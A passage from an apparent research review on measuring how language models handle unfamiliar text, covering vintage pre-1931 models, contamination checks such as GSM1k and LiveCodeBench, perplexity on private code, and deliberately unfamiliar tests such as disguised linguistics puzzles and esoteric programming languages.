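Another way to exclude a domain is to train only on text from before it existed. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe such a model in *Introducing talkie*. It has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of pre-1931 English text from books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. They call this kind of model a vintage language model, a term they credit to Owain Evans.

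They also trained a twin model with the same architecture and compute on FineWeb, a modern web corpus. The twin makes talkie especially useful, because most comparisons between old and new models also involve differences in size and training. Both models are on talkie's Hugging Face page, so others can test them further.

Computer programs are outside the vintage model's intended training data. Levine and colleagues tested pairs of vintage and modern models of several sizes on HumanEval, with a few randomly chosen Python functions in the prompt as examples. Each model had 100 attempts at each problem, and a problem counted as solved if any attempt was correct. The vintage models improved slowly with scale, but did far worse than the modern models, whose web data included code.

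All the vintage models' correct programs were either a single simple line, such as one that adds two inputs, or a small change to an example. One problem contained a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet. The model had to write the decoder, so it copied the function and changed a plus sign to a minus sign. Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. It may, but a model that copies code and makes small changes could also find the answer by luck in 100 attempts.

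The difference was smaller on the other tests. Talkie did about as well as its twin on core language understanding and numeracy, even though its training text was at least ninety years old. It did worse on knowledge tests, but removing questions that would make no sense to someone in 1930 roughly halved the gap.

The cause of the other half is less clear. The vintage corpus differs from the web in subject, style and text quality, as well as date. Machine transcriptions of old books contain many errors. In controlled experiments, models trained on ordinary machine transcriptions learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple cleaning raised this to about 70%. Transcription errors could therefore account for a good part of the remaining knowledge gap.

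Leaked later text would have the opposite effect. An earlier 7-billion-parameter version of talkie correctly named Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and described some of his legislation. The 13-billion-parameter model has some information about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Such leaks can come from misdated documents or from modern introductions to old books. They mean that the model is not free of contamination by construction, contrary to what Levine and colleagues say.

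For Python, though, a leak would normally help the vintage models, so it cannot explain why they did badly. Scanning errors could lower their scores, but a loss of roughly 30% in learning efficiency seems too small to explain such a large gap. More likely, the models did badly because they had no training on code and a few examples were a poor substitute. The shift to Python is still far more extreme than the one from reviews to tweets, because a programming language has its own grammar as well as its own style.

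When Levine and colleagues published these results in April 2026, they were training a larger model, comparable to GPT-3, which they planned to release that summer. Larger pairs of models could show whether the vintage models' progress on Python continues beyond short programs.

### Old topics and old prose

Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, built TypewriterLM, a 7.24-billion-parameter model trained on English text from 1700 to 1913. They had 54 billion tokens, about a fifth of the text talkie had, and made more than two passes over them. TypewriterLM has no matching model trained on web text, so its results show the effect of its data less directly than talkie's do. It scored 36.1% on HellaSwag, compared with 49.8% for talkie and 48.8% for GPT-2 XL, a much smaller 2019 model trained on web text.

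Their most useful experiment separates topic from style. They kept only HellaSwag items about fairly timeless activities, such as cooking, fishing and caring for animals. They then used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to rewrite items from this group in 1800s prose, so that "baking cookies" might become "baking biscuits at the hearth". The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Model | Latest training text | Timeless topics, modern prose | Timeless topics, old prose |
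|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 2019 | 48.2 | 41.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 66.2 | 54.0 |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 32.3 | 36.0 |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 36.2 | 40.0 |
| talkie | 1930 | 51.2 | 52.3 |

Removing modern topics had hardly changed the scores, but rewriting the items in the new prose style changed them more. The modern models lost 7 to 12 points, while GPT-1900 and TypewriterLM gained about 4. Talkie's small gain was not statistically significant. If the rewriting had only made the items harder or easier, all the scores should have moved in the same direction. The opposite changes are good evidence that familiarity with a style affects accuracy even when the task stays the same.

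This test is closer to the shift from reviews to tweets than the Python test is. But the modern models had probably trained on some old books, so nineteenth-century prose was rare in their training data rather than absent. Even after its score fell, Qwen3-4B scored higher than any of the vintage models. A strong model can thus outperform a weaker one even when the style of the text is more familiar to the weaker one, so a high score on shifted text does not show that the shift had no effect.

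Luo and colleagues also measured leaks by asking the models about historical events. Under their lenient rule, an answer was correct if it gave accurate information beyond what was in the question, even without the right year. The instruction-trained version of talkie answered correctly for 53.3% of events before its cutoff and 0.9% of those after it. TypewriterLM's two instruction-trained versions scored about 20% before the cutoff and at most 0.6% after it. Leaks therefore seem rare, but the models also missed many events from before their cutoffs, so they may have failed to recall some later events that had leaked.

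Some leaks in TypewriterLM occurred because library catalogues may date a journal by the year its series began, so later volumes can pass a date filter. Luo and colleagues traced an answer about the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 to such a volume. Historical text makes the boundary of a domain clearer than most web text does, but researchers still need to check it.

### Diverse data as a third explanation

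A model may also do well on unfamiliar text because it learned a more general rule from varied training data. In that case, removing the test domain would hurt performance little as long as the remaining data stayed diverse. Researchers can distinguish this from hidden exposure to the test domain by training small models from scratch on examples they create themselves.

In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) used sequences of three arbitrary tokens. In the pattern ABB, the third token repeats the second, and in ABA it repeats the first. A model received one complete sequence and the first two tokens of another, and had to finish the second in the same pattern. For example, it should complete "cup tree tree, lamp door" with "door".

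In some training sets, each token always played the same role, so "lamp" might appear only as an A. A model could then learn each token's role and ignore the pattern. Li and Webb reversed the roles at test time. When the training data was fully biased in this way, models trained with 100 tokens and two patterns did well on ordinary tests but failed the reversed one. Models with a larger vocabulary passed the reversed test at every level of bias. A likely reason is that the roles of 100 tokens are easy to memorize, while with thousands of tokens the general pattern becomes easier to learn.

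The tweet about the bus contains the same kind of conflict. "Brilliant" is nearly always praise in a product review, but here it is part of a complaint. A model that has learned only to associate the word with praise will get the label wrong. A model trained on more varied uses of the word might have learned to check whether praise fits the situation.

To look for the rule inside the models, Li and Webb replaced the internal signal for one pattern with the signal for the other and checked whether the answer changed to match. In models trained without the role bias, it did so in 5% of cases with 100 tokens and in nearly all cases with 500 or more. With 100 tokens but ten patterns instead of two, the figure was 95%. Simpler networks without the transformer's attention mechanism gave similar results, so the diversity of the data mattered more than the architecture.

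*When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (Goddard, Smith and colleagues, 2025) examines how diverse the training tasks must be for a model to generalize beyond them. Each task was a hidden list of ten weights, w, corresponding to a point on a sphere in ten dimensions. A small transformer received example inputs x with their outputs y = wᵀx, the weighted sum of the input's ten numbers, and had to predict the output for a new input. The researchers trained it only on tasks from a cap on the sphere, made up of the points within an angle φ of a fixed point.

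When φ was below about 120 degrees, the models did well on new tasks inside the cap and worse outside it. Above 120 degrees, they did about equally well everywhere, including on the opposite side of the sphere. The models had switched from a specialized solution to a general one, although their training data still lacked part of the task space.

The missing part was small, however. In ten dimensions, a cap of 120 degrees covers about 94% of the sphere. When the researchers added noise to the outputs, the switch came at about 135 degrees, where the cap covers more than 99%. Full generalization therefore required training on nearly all the possible tasks, but partial generalization appeared from about 45 degrees, where the cap covers less than 1% of the sphere.

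Both experiments used tasks with an exact rule that works for every input. Sentiment has no such rule, and people disagree about whether some tweets are neutral. The CLIP results also suggest that diverse training data has to include the kind of variation found in the test. A model trained on 57 million natural images, covering a wide range of objects and scenes, did less than half as well on renditions as a model whose training data included some renditions.

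## Tests whose text or answers did not exist at training time

Testing an existing model on text written after its training cutoff takes much less compute than retraining a large model without one domain. A model with a June cutoff cannot have trained on a tweet from the following December or on anyone's label for it, so the share of leaked items, c in the inflation formula, is zero.

A date after training guarantees only that a test item is new. Yuan and colleagues accepted only newer data as a confirmed distribution shift for large language models, but newer tweets can still come from a familiar domain and be used for a familiar task. Depending on the test, the new part may be the text or the answer.

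| Test | New to the model | Often familiar |
|---|---|---|
| Rewritten or refreshed benchmark | The items and their answers | Domain, format, method of solution |
| Recent or private text | The exact wording | Domain, style, much of the content |
| Open problem | The answer | The question, its field, many of the methods |

### A newly written twin of GSM8K

In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) commissioned 1,205 new problems in the style of GSM8K, called GSM1k, to test how much models' performance depended on the particular problems in GSM8K. If a model does worse on the new problems, and they are no harder, it has probably benefited from training on the old ones or on very similar ones.

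Zhang and colleagues put much of their effort into matching GSM8K's difficulty. Writers looked at three GSM8K problems with a given number of steps and wrote a new one with the same number, without help from a language model. Other people then solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and Zhang and colleagues discarded it if their answer differed from the intended one. Of 2,108 problems, 1,375 passed every check. Zhang and colleagues then dropped 170 of these to match the size of GSM8K's answers, because models do worse with large numbers.

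In fifteen minutes, people solved an average of 4.36 new problems or 4.07 GSM8K problems, so the new test may be slightly easier. Other people tried to pick the one new problem out of five and succeeded 21.8% of the time, against 20% for guessing. GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, whose training data predates GSM8K, did about equally well on both tests. This is the most direct check of whether the tests are equally hard for models, but it is weak evidence because models that old solve few such problems, which leaves little room for a difference.

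Among the models of 2024, the largest drop in score from GSM8K to GSM1k was 8%. Nearly all the Phi and Mistral models did better on the old problems, and Yi, Xwin, Gemma and CodeLlama models showed the same pattern more weakly. Gemini, GPT and Claude models had little or no gap, and some Claude models did better on the new problems. For a single model that solves about 80% of the problems, the standard error of the gap is roughly 1.6 points, so a gap of less than three points could easily be luck, and a pattern across a whole family is better evidence than one model's gap.

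Models that assigned a higher probability to GSM8K's text also tended to have larger gaps (Spearman's r² was 0.36). Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign of partial memorization. But training on many imitations of GSM8K problems could have a similar effect, and most of the variation remains unexplained.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the best models have small gaps either because their developers filtered the training data more carefully or because the models reason well enough to solve new problems whether or not they trained on the old ones. They lean towards the second explanation because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a gap, and Mistral is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone. However, a model that solves 95% of new problems can score at most five points higher on the old test, even if it has memorized all of it, so a small gap at the top doesn't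 show that the training data was clean.

Weaker models that scored lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K could reason too. Phi-2, whose accuracy dropped by 6%, still solved more than half of the new problems. But GSM1k's designers made it as similar to GSM8K as they could, and every prompt contained five worked examples from GSM8K's training set, so success on GSM1k shows generalization to new problems of a very familiar kind.

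### Benchmarks that put a date on each problem

LiveBench and LiveCodeBench, both introduced in 2024, add new items over time. LiveBench draws on recent sources such as mathematics competitions, news articles and research papers. LiveCodeBench collects problems from programming contests and records when each appeared, so evaluators can compare a model's accuracy on problems published before and after its training cutoff.

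A drop after the cutoff could mean that the earlier problems leaked, or that the later ones are harder. A second model whose cutoff precedes both periods can help to separate the two explanations. If A is the accuracy of the model under suspicion and B that of the control, then

estimated effect of exposure = (A_old − A_new) − (B_old − B_new).

If the first model falls from 70% to 52% and the control from 48% to 38%, harder problems would account for ten of the first model's eighteen lost points and exposure for the other eight. This assumes that harder problems lower both models' scores by the same number of points, which is doubtful if one model solves nearly everything or nearly nothing. Zhang and colleagues' check with GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B follows the same logic.

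The original LiveCodeBench paper found that a DeepSeek coding model's accuracy fell sharply on problems that LeetCode published after the model's release in September 2023, while several other models stayed fairly steady over the same months. A general rise in difficulty would have lowered the other models' accuracy too. The drop was mostly confined to LeetCode, which suggests that exposure can vary between websites even within one narrow domain.

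Maintainers often deliberately change a benchmark's difficulty when they refresh it. LiveBench's maintainers add harder questions as models improve, so a model's scores on two releases are not directly comparable, and a lower score on the newer release is not a sign of contamination.

Developers still used dated problems in 2026, but the choice of date matters. During reinforcement learning, Microsoft AI (2026) tracked MAI-Thinking-1 on a hard subset of LiveCodeBench, restricted to problems from after January 2025. Those problems were new to the models of 2024, but a 2026 model may have trained on text from 2025, so the filter no longer guarantees that the problems are unseen. The results also cannot be compared with scores on the full set, because the subset contains only hard problems.

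### Predicting new and private text

A test can also do without questions and answers and measure how well a model predicts text it cannot have trained on. Prediction is equivalent to compression, because a program can use the model's probabilities to store the text in fewer bits when the predictions are better. The file takes about −Σ log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the model gave each successive token.

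*Evaluating Large Language Models for Generalization and Robustness via Data Compression* (2024) measured how well 14 models compressed material from 2017 to 2023, including Wikipedia, news, code and scientific papers. Many of the models compressed text from after their cutoff significantly worse than older text. They had the most trouble with news and code, and did especially well on scientific papers.

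That drop is ambiguous in the same way as a drop in accuracy. A model may have memorized old articles, or the new ones may be full of people and events that any model would struggle to predict without prior information. News changes from month to month far more than the prose of scientific papers does, so the pattern fits the second explanation at least as well. The same control would help, because a model with a later cutoff shows how predictable the new text is after training on text from that period.

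Private text can serve as a test even if it was written before the model was trained. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed perplexity as a common measure of progress for AI developers. Pachocki also published OpenAI's own results, measured on its internal code. According to Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5*, OpenAI had kept its internal code out of GPT-4.5's training data so that the code could serve as a clean test.

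Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen*, reports an average loss per token of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a recent model, which is a fall in perplexity from 2.7 to 2.1. Most of the fall is recent. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the data and found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that.

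Loss per token also depends on how a model's tokenizer divides the text. If one tokenizer splits a file into 1,000 tokens and the loss is 0.90 per token, the total loss is 900. If a second tokenizer splits the same file into 900 tokens, equally good predictions would give a loss of 1.00 per token. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi (2026) reports a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which could hide some of the progress between them. OpenAI also acknowledges that its test dataset is small.

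The more important problem for the question of exposure is that code is a familiar domain. OpenAI's private files probably use the same programming languages and many of the same libraries as millions of public files. The philosopher Toby Ord objected that recent models train with more focus on code, so their lower loss may partly reflect exposure to the domain rather than a general gain in ability.

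Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* provides some evidence against this objection. Ivanov measured how well 19 open models predicted web text, code and a mixture of other text, all newer than every model's training cutoff, and corrected for differences between their tokenizers. Models that predicted one kind of text well generally predicted the others well too. But the models ranged from 8 billion to a trillion parameters, and the larger ones would probably be better at predicting all three even if extra training on code had lowered some models' loss on code. The correlations between individual datasets were also weaker. Measuring the effect of domain exposure would require models that differ only in how much code they trained on.

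### What a low loss leaves out

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), chief science officer of OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, replies to Pachocki on the company's behalf. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but objects to using it alone to limit AI development. Loss measures a model as it stands after pretraining, so it misses everything the model gains from reinforcement learning.

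The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026) reports Kaplan's figures on loss and capability in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想*. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal measure of overall capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but also a lower score, 137 against 149. In Ivanov's data, capability also rose among open models with equal perplexity, by 6.9 points a year on a public index, about half as fast as the best open models improved overall.

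Sentiment tests under distribution shift show the same gap between predicting a text's words and classifying its sentiment. LLaMA-7B, with only pretraining, labelled the SemEval tweets barely better than chance. Measuring how well it predicted the words of those tweets would not have revealed this.

Kaplan also considers loss easy to game, because a developer could change its training to make the loss look worse without making the model less capable. Ivanov's extreme example is a model that never writes the letter Z, which has infinite perplexity on any text containing one but could be arbitrarily capable. This helps a developer that wants to stay under a limit. A developer that wanted to advertise robustness would instead want a lower loss, and could get it by adding more training text from the test's domain.

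Even without gaming, a model with lower loss can be less accurate. Suppose two classifiers label tweets as positive or negative. The first is right 80% of the time and always gives its chosen label a probability of 0.6. Its average loss is −0.8 · ln 0.6 − 0.2 · ln 0.4, or about 0.59. The second is right only 75% of the time but always gives its chosen label a probability of 0.75, so its loss is about 0.56. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) analyses this trade-off between confidence and accuracy. It also proves, for a class of transformers, that if a model predicts some sequence accurately and confidently, there is another sequence on which its perplexity is very low but its prediction is wrong.

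### Open problems

New benchmark items usually have answers that their writers found by well-known methods, whereas nobody knows the answer to an open problem. In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. On a suitable grid, the number of these pairs grows only slightly faster than n. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better, so that for every ε > 0 the number stays below n^(1+ε) once n is large enough.

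An internal OpenAI model disproved this in May 2026 by showing that, for some fixed ε, there are arrangements of arbitrarily many points that exceed the bound. The Decoder reported that month in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* that nine outside mathematicians had verified the proof.

By July, a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable had shown that the Jacobian conjecture is false in three or more dimensions. The conjecture concerns maps that use polynomials to turn n numbers into n numbers. The Jacobian determinant of such a map describes how much it stretches volume near each point. According to the conjecture, if this determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, the map has an inverse that also consists of polynomials. One can check such a counterexample by computing the determinant and confirming that the map sends two different points to the same place.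 The mathematician Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026) that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify but highly unlikely to be found by brute force.

These results refute a pure retrieval account, on which a model answers correctly only if its training data contained the answer in some wording. No corpus contained either answer, unless every specialist had overlooked a publication. Tao's remark also counts against blind search as an explanation of the Jacobian result. The model's training, the people who used it, or both must have directed the search towards promising maps.

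A weaker account is still possible, in which models retrieve known techniques and combine them in new ways. It is unclear what result would refute this account, because much human mathematics also fits the description.

Neither problem tests robustness to an unfamiliar domain. Although the answers were new, the language of the questions was familiar, because mathematicians had written about both problems for decades. The training data very probably contained the statements, the definitions and many partial results. By contrast, deciding whether the author of a tweet in an unfamiliar style is pleased may take no ingenuity, provided the model can interpret the text. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's lower accuracy on GSM8K problems in other varieties of English may be a sign that a model can be good at solving problems but less good at interpreting unfamiliar language.

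Famous successes don't provide an accuracy rate, because developers announce the problems their models solve and the number of failed attempts is usually unknown. In mathematics, developers can also check many candidate answers and discard the wrong ones, but there is no comparable check for the sentiment of a tweet.

### How new tests lose their value

A stated cutoff may not cover all of training, because developers often give one date for a model while later stages use newer material. A check of the pretraining cutoff alone would have missed the ZebraLogic puzzles that leaked into Olmo 3's reinforcement learning data. Documents can also be misdated, as the leaks in vintage models show. Leaving several months between the cutoff and the test reduces the risk from later stages, but only if the developer reports the latest date for every stage.

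A model that can search the web during a test can find answers it never trained on. If a contest problem appeared yesterday and someone posted a solution an hour later, the model can look it up. Its score then partly measures its ability to search, which may be useful but is not generalization. Evaluators have to turn search off or inspect what the model retrieved.

New items can also repeat old ones. Spiesberger and colleagues found problems closely related to most CodeForces problems in Olmo 3's training data. Contest writers reuse a common set of algorithms, so next month's problems will probably also resemble many in existing data. GSM1k's writers worked directly from GSM8K examples. Searching the older data for semantic duplicates would show how much of a new test differs from it in more than wording, but this requires access to that data.

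A published test can end up in the training data of later models. Zhang and colleagues kept GSM1k private at first and promised to release it by June 2025, but to test closed models they had to send the problems to the companies that run those models. They therefore held back some problems that had passed every quality check. If a later model does much better on the test's 1,205 problems than on the reserved ones, the test has probably leaked. This comparison isn't possible for an open problem. The Jacobian counterexample is now on the web, so a future model that produces it may only be recalling it.

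## Text domains designed to be absent from the web

Test items written after a model's training cutoff may still come from a domain in its training data, and retraining a model without that domain is expensive. A third approach is to test models on a domain that hardly appears on the web, either because it is very rare or because someone invented it for the test.

### What a new domain needs

On an ideal test of this kind, a high score would mean that the model can handle unfamiliar text, and a low score would mean that it failed because the text was unfamiliar. A good test has to rule out other explanations for both results.

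Suppose a researcher invents the logbook of a ferry company whose crews indicate a bad crossing only through conventions, such as the order in which they list the cargo and the weather. The prompt explains the conventions and includes some sample entries, and the model has to decide whether the crew was pleased with the crossing.

A model could do well because its training data contained something similar, so the researcher has to search open corpora, and searching for shared wording is not enough. When Spiesberger and colleagues ran published filters on the semantic duplicates they had found in Olmo 3's data, the filters together caught 10.9% of the duplicates of CodeForces problems and 0.6% of the duplicates of MBPP problems. A search by meaning would catch more. Here it would probably find many real ships' logs, and the researcher would have to judge whether their conventions are close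 enough to have helped the model.

Even a thorough search cannot prove that a text domain is absent from a corpus. If a researcher searches a random 1% of the corpus and finds nothing, the whole corpus could still contain about 300 relevant documents, since the chance of missing all of them is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. For closed models, outsiders have only indirect evidence that a domain is rare in the training data.

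A high score is also uninformative if the model can easily translate the new domain into a familiar one. If "grey gulls" always means "terrible", a model can swap the words back and classify the logbook entry as an ordinary review. The conventions need to interact, so that the same phrase is praise in one entry and a complaint in another. A reader can eventually paraphrase any text they understand, so the requirement is only that most of the difficulty lies in finding the paraphrase.

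A low score may mean that the prompt left something out. The researcher can check this by giving the same prompt to competent people who have never encountered the domain. The researcher can also remove a necessary convention from the prompt. If accuracy doesn't fall, the model is getting its answers from somewhere other than the prompt.

The task may also be hard in any domain, so the test needs a matched familiar version, in this case ordinary reviews of the same crossings with the same opinions. Scores on both versions should be well above guessing and well below 100%, because two models that both score zero or both score 100% may still differ in ability at the task.

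The answers have to be checkable, but checking them is difficult in an invented domain because nobody grew up with it. The researcher can start from a recorded opinion, write an entry that expresses it, and then confirm that independent readers can identify it from the entry.

Finally, the researcher needs a plan for publication. A leaked test item reveals only one answer, but a published explanation of the conventions could make the whole domain familiar to later models, and writing new logbook entries would not help much then. Preparing several unrelated domains and releasing them one at a time would be safer.

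### A precedent from vision

*LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) is such a test for images. The standard test of robustness to damaged images, ImageNet-C, adds effects such as blur, noise and compression errors to photographs. Images with these effects are common on the web, and the researchers easily found some in the LAION dataset. They therefore designed six distortions that should be very rare even in web-scale data.

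One distortion rebuilds the photograph as a mosaic of small pictures with matching colours. The others turn it into bent vertical lines, shift and recolour horizontal strips, cover it with geometric shapes or stickers, or change its brightness in a checkerboard pattern. Each distortion comes in five levels of strength. The task is to sort the images into 16 broad classes, such as dogs, boats and chairs.

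The evidence that LAION-C's distortions are new is suggestive but incomplete. Li and colleagues showed that LAION-C is harder for models than ImageNet-C, but a test can be hard without being unfamiliar. They also found that LAION-C's image features are farther from LAION's than ImageNet-C's are (a distance of about 70 versus 40), which supports the view that the new distortions are less common. But photo mosaics and glitch art existed long before the test, so some of the distortions are probably rare in LAION rather than absent.

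There is better evidence that the test is solvable. Nineteen people classified distorted images in 11,400 laboratory trials. The researchers also fine-tuned a large CLIP model on more than 336,000 other images with the same distortions. The table shows its accuracy in percent.

| Images | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Undistorted | 99.8 | 99.2 |
| Checkerboard | 88.2 | 97.8 |
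| Glitched strips | 69.8 | 96.8 |
| Geometric shapes | 64.4 | 89.8 |
| Vertical lines | 51.2 | 93.6 |
| Mosaic | 45.2 | 80.6 |
| Stickers | 24.6 | 67.4 |

The undistorted images serve as the matched familiar version, so the table gives a rough estimate of how much unfamiliarity lowers accuracy. Stickers lowered accuracy by 75.2 points before fine-tuning and by 31.8 points after it, so training on the distortion recovered 43.4 points. For the checkerboard, training recovered 10.2 points and left a loss of 1.4. However, the training images had labels, so the recovered points reflect practice at classifying distorted images as well as familiarity with how they look.

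The best models did much better than the best person on stickers, geometric shapes and the checkerboard. On the other three distortions the two did about equally well, except that people did better on the strongest vertical lines. The comparison favours the models somewhat, because it compares the best of 58 models with the best of 19 people, who had 2.5 seconds to look at each image. Still, it shows that models can do well on images designed to be unfamiliar, so an OOD test can be valid even if models score highly on it.

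A text version of LAION-C is harder to build. People can still recognize a dog in an image partly covered by stickers, but heavily corrupting a sentence removes the words that carry its meaning, and light corruption, such as typos, is common online. Researchers have therefore mostly turned to rare or altered languages.

### Translating Kalamang from a grammar book

In *Machine Translation from One Book*, Tanzer and colleagues tested whether models could translate between English and Kalamang using a grammar book, a word list and a few hundred translated sentences. Kalamang was documented only recently and, according to *Cartridges* (2025), has virtually no web presence. Early results suggested that a model could learn a language from a description of it, as a linguist might.

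Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*, tested which part of the book was responsible. They separated its translated examples and word pairs from its grammar explanations, and gave each part to Gemini 1.5 Flash. The table shows chrF++ scores, which measure how closely a translation's characters and words match a reference translation, from 0 to 100.

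| Material in the prompt | English to Kalamang | Kalamang to English |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Explanations of grammar | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Translated examples and word pairs | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Whole book | 34.4 | 34.4 |

The examples account for nearly all of the gain. In translation into Kalamang, the whole book leads the examples alone by 3.6 points, but the lead shrinks to 0.7 when the examples come in a cleaner format with word-by-word notes. Aycock and colleagues found that scores closely followed the share of the test's vocabulary that appeared in the prompt. A small translation model fine-tuned on the examples translated into Kalamang about as well as Gemini did with the whole book.

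The model learned something from the prompt, since it could hardly translate Kalamang without it. But it seems to have relied more on matching words and sentences than on applying grammatical rules. The grammar book is written for linguists rather than learners, so it may not have been a fair source of instruction. In a different task, the model had to pick the original Kalamang sentence over a scrambled one, and adding a long, standardized list of Kalamang and English grammatical features to the examples raised accuracy by up to 3 points.

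Kalamang is nearly absent from the web, although its dictionary and grammar are published. The translation test built on it meets the other conditions less well. A model can translate a word that is missing from the prompt only by luck, so some of the lost score comes from missing information. Tanzer and colleagues compared models with a person who had studied the book, but Aycock and colleagues point out that this person may have learned from the test sentences along the way. The test also has no matched version in a familiar language.

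All the scores above come from 2024 models, so they are weak evidence of how current models perform. Some researchers try to keep the test usable. *SIEVE* (2026), for example, uses it to study how models learn from written material but prints no Kalamang examples, to avoid leaking them into training data.

### Disguised linguistics puzzles

Puzzles from linguistics olympiads come with better evidence that the prompt contains enough information to solve them. A typical puzzle gives school students some phrases in an unfamiliar language with their translations. The students have to work out the rules and translate new phrases.

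However, models may already know the language in a puzzle. GPT-4o could translate "A doctor went to Wales" into Welsh even without the examples needed to solve the puzzle. Khouja, Yang and colleagues (2025) therefore disguised 82 UK olympiad puzzles in *LingOly-TOO* by systematically replacing letters. The replacements had to preserve the patterns on which the solutions depend. For example, the Turkish suffix meaning "without" is -siz after e or i and -suz after o or u. Swapping letters at random would break up these vowel pairs and could make the puzzle unsolvable, so the researchers wrote separate replacement rules for each puzzle.

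The best models scored about 0.59 on the original puzzles, where 1 means every answer is correct. GPT-5 had the best score on the disguised puzzles, 0.48. The drop was largest for widely spoken languages such as Japanese, Finnish and Italian, as expected if models had been using their knowledge of these languages. The drop was similar on five puzzles that the olympiad had not yet published, so memorized puzzles cannot be the whole explanation.

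Disguising a puzzle could also make it harder for reasons unrelated to a model's training data. To measure this, Khouja and colleagues gave 172 people either original or disguised versions of six easy puzzles. The disguise lowered people's scores by 5.7%. On the same puzzles, it lowered models' scores by 8.6% on average, but by only 5.8% for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. So at least on easy puzzles, nearly all of the reasoning models' loss may come from the awkward spelling rather than from lack of exposure to the language. The drop from 0.59 to 0.48 on the full test therefore probably overstates how much scores fall because the language is unfamiliar.

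A model could in principle break a letter-for-letter disguise as a cipher. This would be difficult with a dozen short phrases, especially in a rare language, and the low scores when the necessary examples were removed suggest that it seldom happened. Without those examples, GPT-4o scored 0.08 on original puzzles and 0.02 on disguised ones.

Removing a single example gives a finer check. In *Load-Bearing Context*, Majmudar and Filatova (2026) searched 53 undisguised UK puzzles for examples containing a word that appeared in no other example but was part of a question or its answer. They found at least one in 46 puzzles. They then deleted the most important example from each puzzle and told three models to decline any question they could no longer answer.

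The models almost never declined to answer because of the deletion. Gemini 3 Flash, the best of them, averaged 0.73 on the original puzzles and 0.66 after the deletions. In 21 of the 53 puzzles, it did at least as well on a version it had judged unsolvable as on the original. Majmudar and Filatova consider recall from training a possible reason but do not claim to have shown it. Chance probably plays a part too, because a deletion usually affects only a few of a puzzle's questions and the models attempted each version once. On a Cherokee puzzle, Gemini's score rose from 0.70 to 0.90 after an important example was removed, more likely through luck than because it had less information.

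Models have improved quickly on new, undisguised puzzles. The blogger yongzx (2025) found in *Can GPT-5 Pro win the gold medal on International Linguistics Olympiad (IOL)?* that GPT-5 Pro fell short of gold on that year's international problems. *The IOL-AI Challenge* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 earned a score equivalent to a gold medal on the next year's contest, which had puzzles in Central Alaskan Yup'ik, Yélî Dnye, Iquito, Sakurabiat and Komnzo. Members of the official jury graded the models' answers by the same rules as the contestants'. Current models could therefore probably score well above GPT-5's 0.48 on disguised puzzles, although the 2026 contest did not disguise its languages.

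### Rare programming languages

Programming languages make two of the conditions easy to meet. A computer can check the answers, and the same problem can be set in both a familiar and an unfamiliar language. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) uses 80 short problems and five languages invented as jokes or challenges. Brainfuck programs, for example, use only eight different symbols to move along a row of memory cells and change their contents. In Whitespace, only spaces, tabs and line breaks count.

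These languages are rare. GitHub has about 685,000 projects tagged as Python, but only 2,028 tagged as Brainfuck and 11 as Shakespeare. The best models solved all 80 problems in Python or JavaScript but at most 11% in the rare languages, even with full documentation in the prompt. Sharma and Chopra attribute the gap to the rare languages being outside the training distribution.

Later results for the same problems complicate this explanation. In *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026) let models edit files, run programs and submit up to three answers per problem. The table shows the percentage of problems GPT-5.4 solved in the four languages both studies used.

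| Language | Tagged projects | One try, no tools | Up to five tries with error messages | Working as an agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brainfuck | 2,028 | 2.5 | 6.2 | 98.8 |
| Whitespace | 125 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Befunge-98 | 86 | 2.5 | 11.2 | 100 |
| Shakespeare | 11 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 100 |

The model went from zero to a perfect score on Whitespace without further training. The first result therefore showed only that it could not write correct programs with little or no chance to test them, not that it was incapable of using the language. Scores near zero tend to hide this difference.

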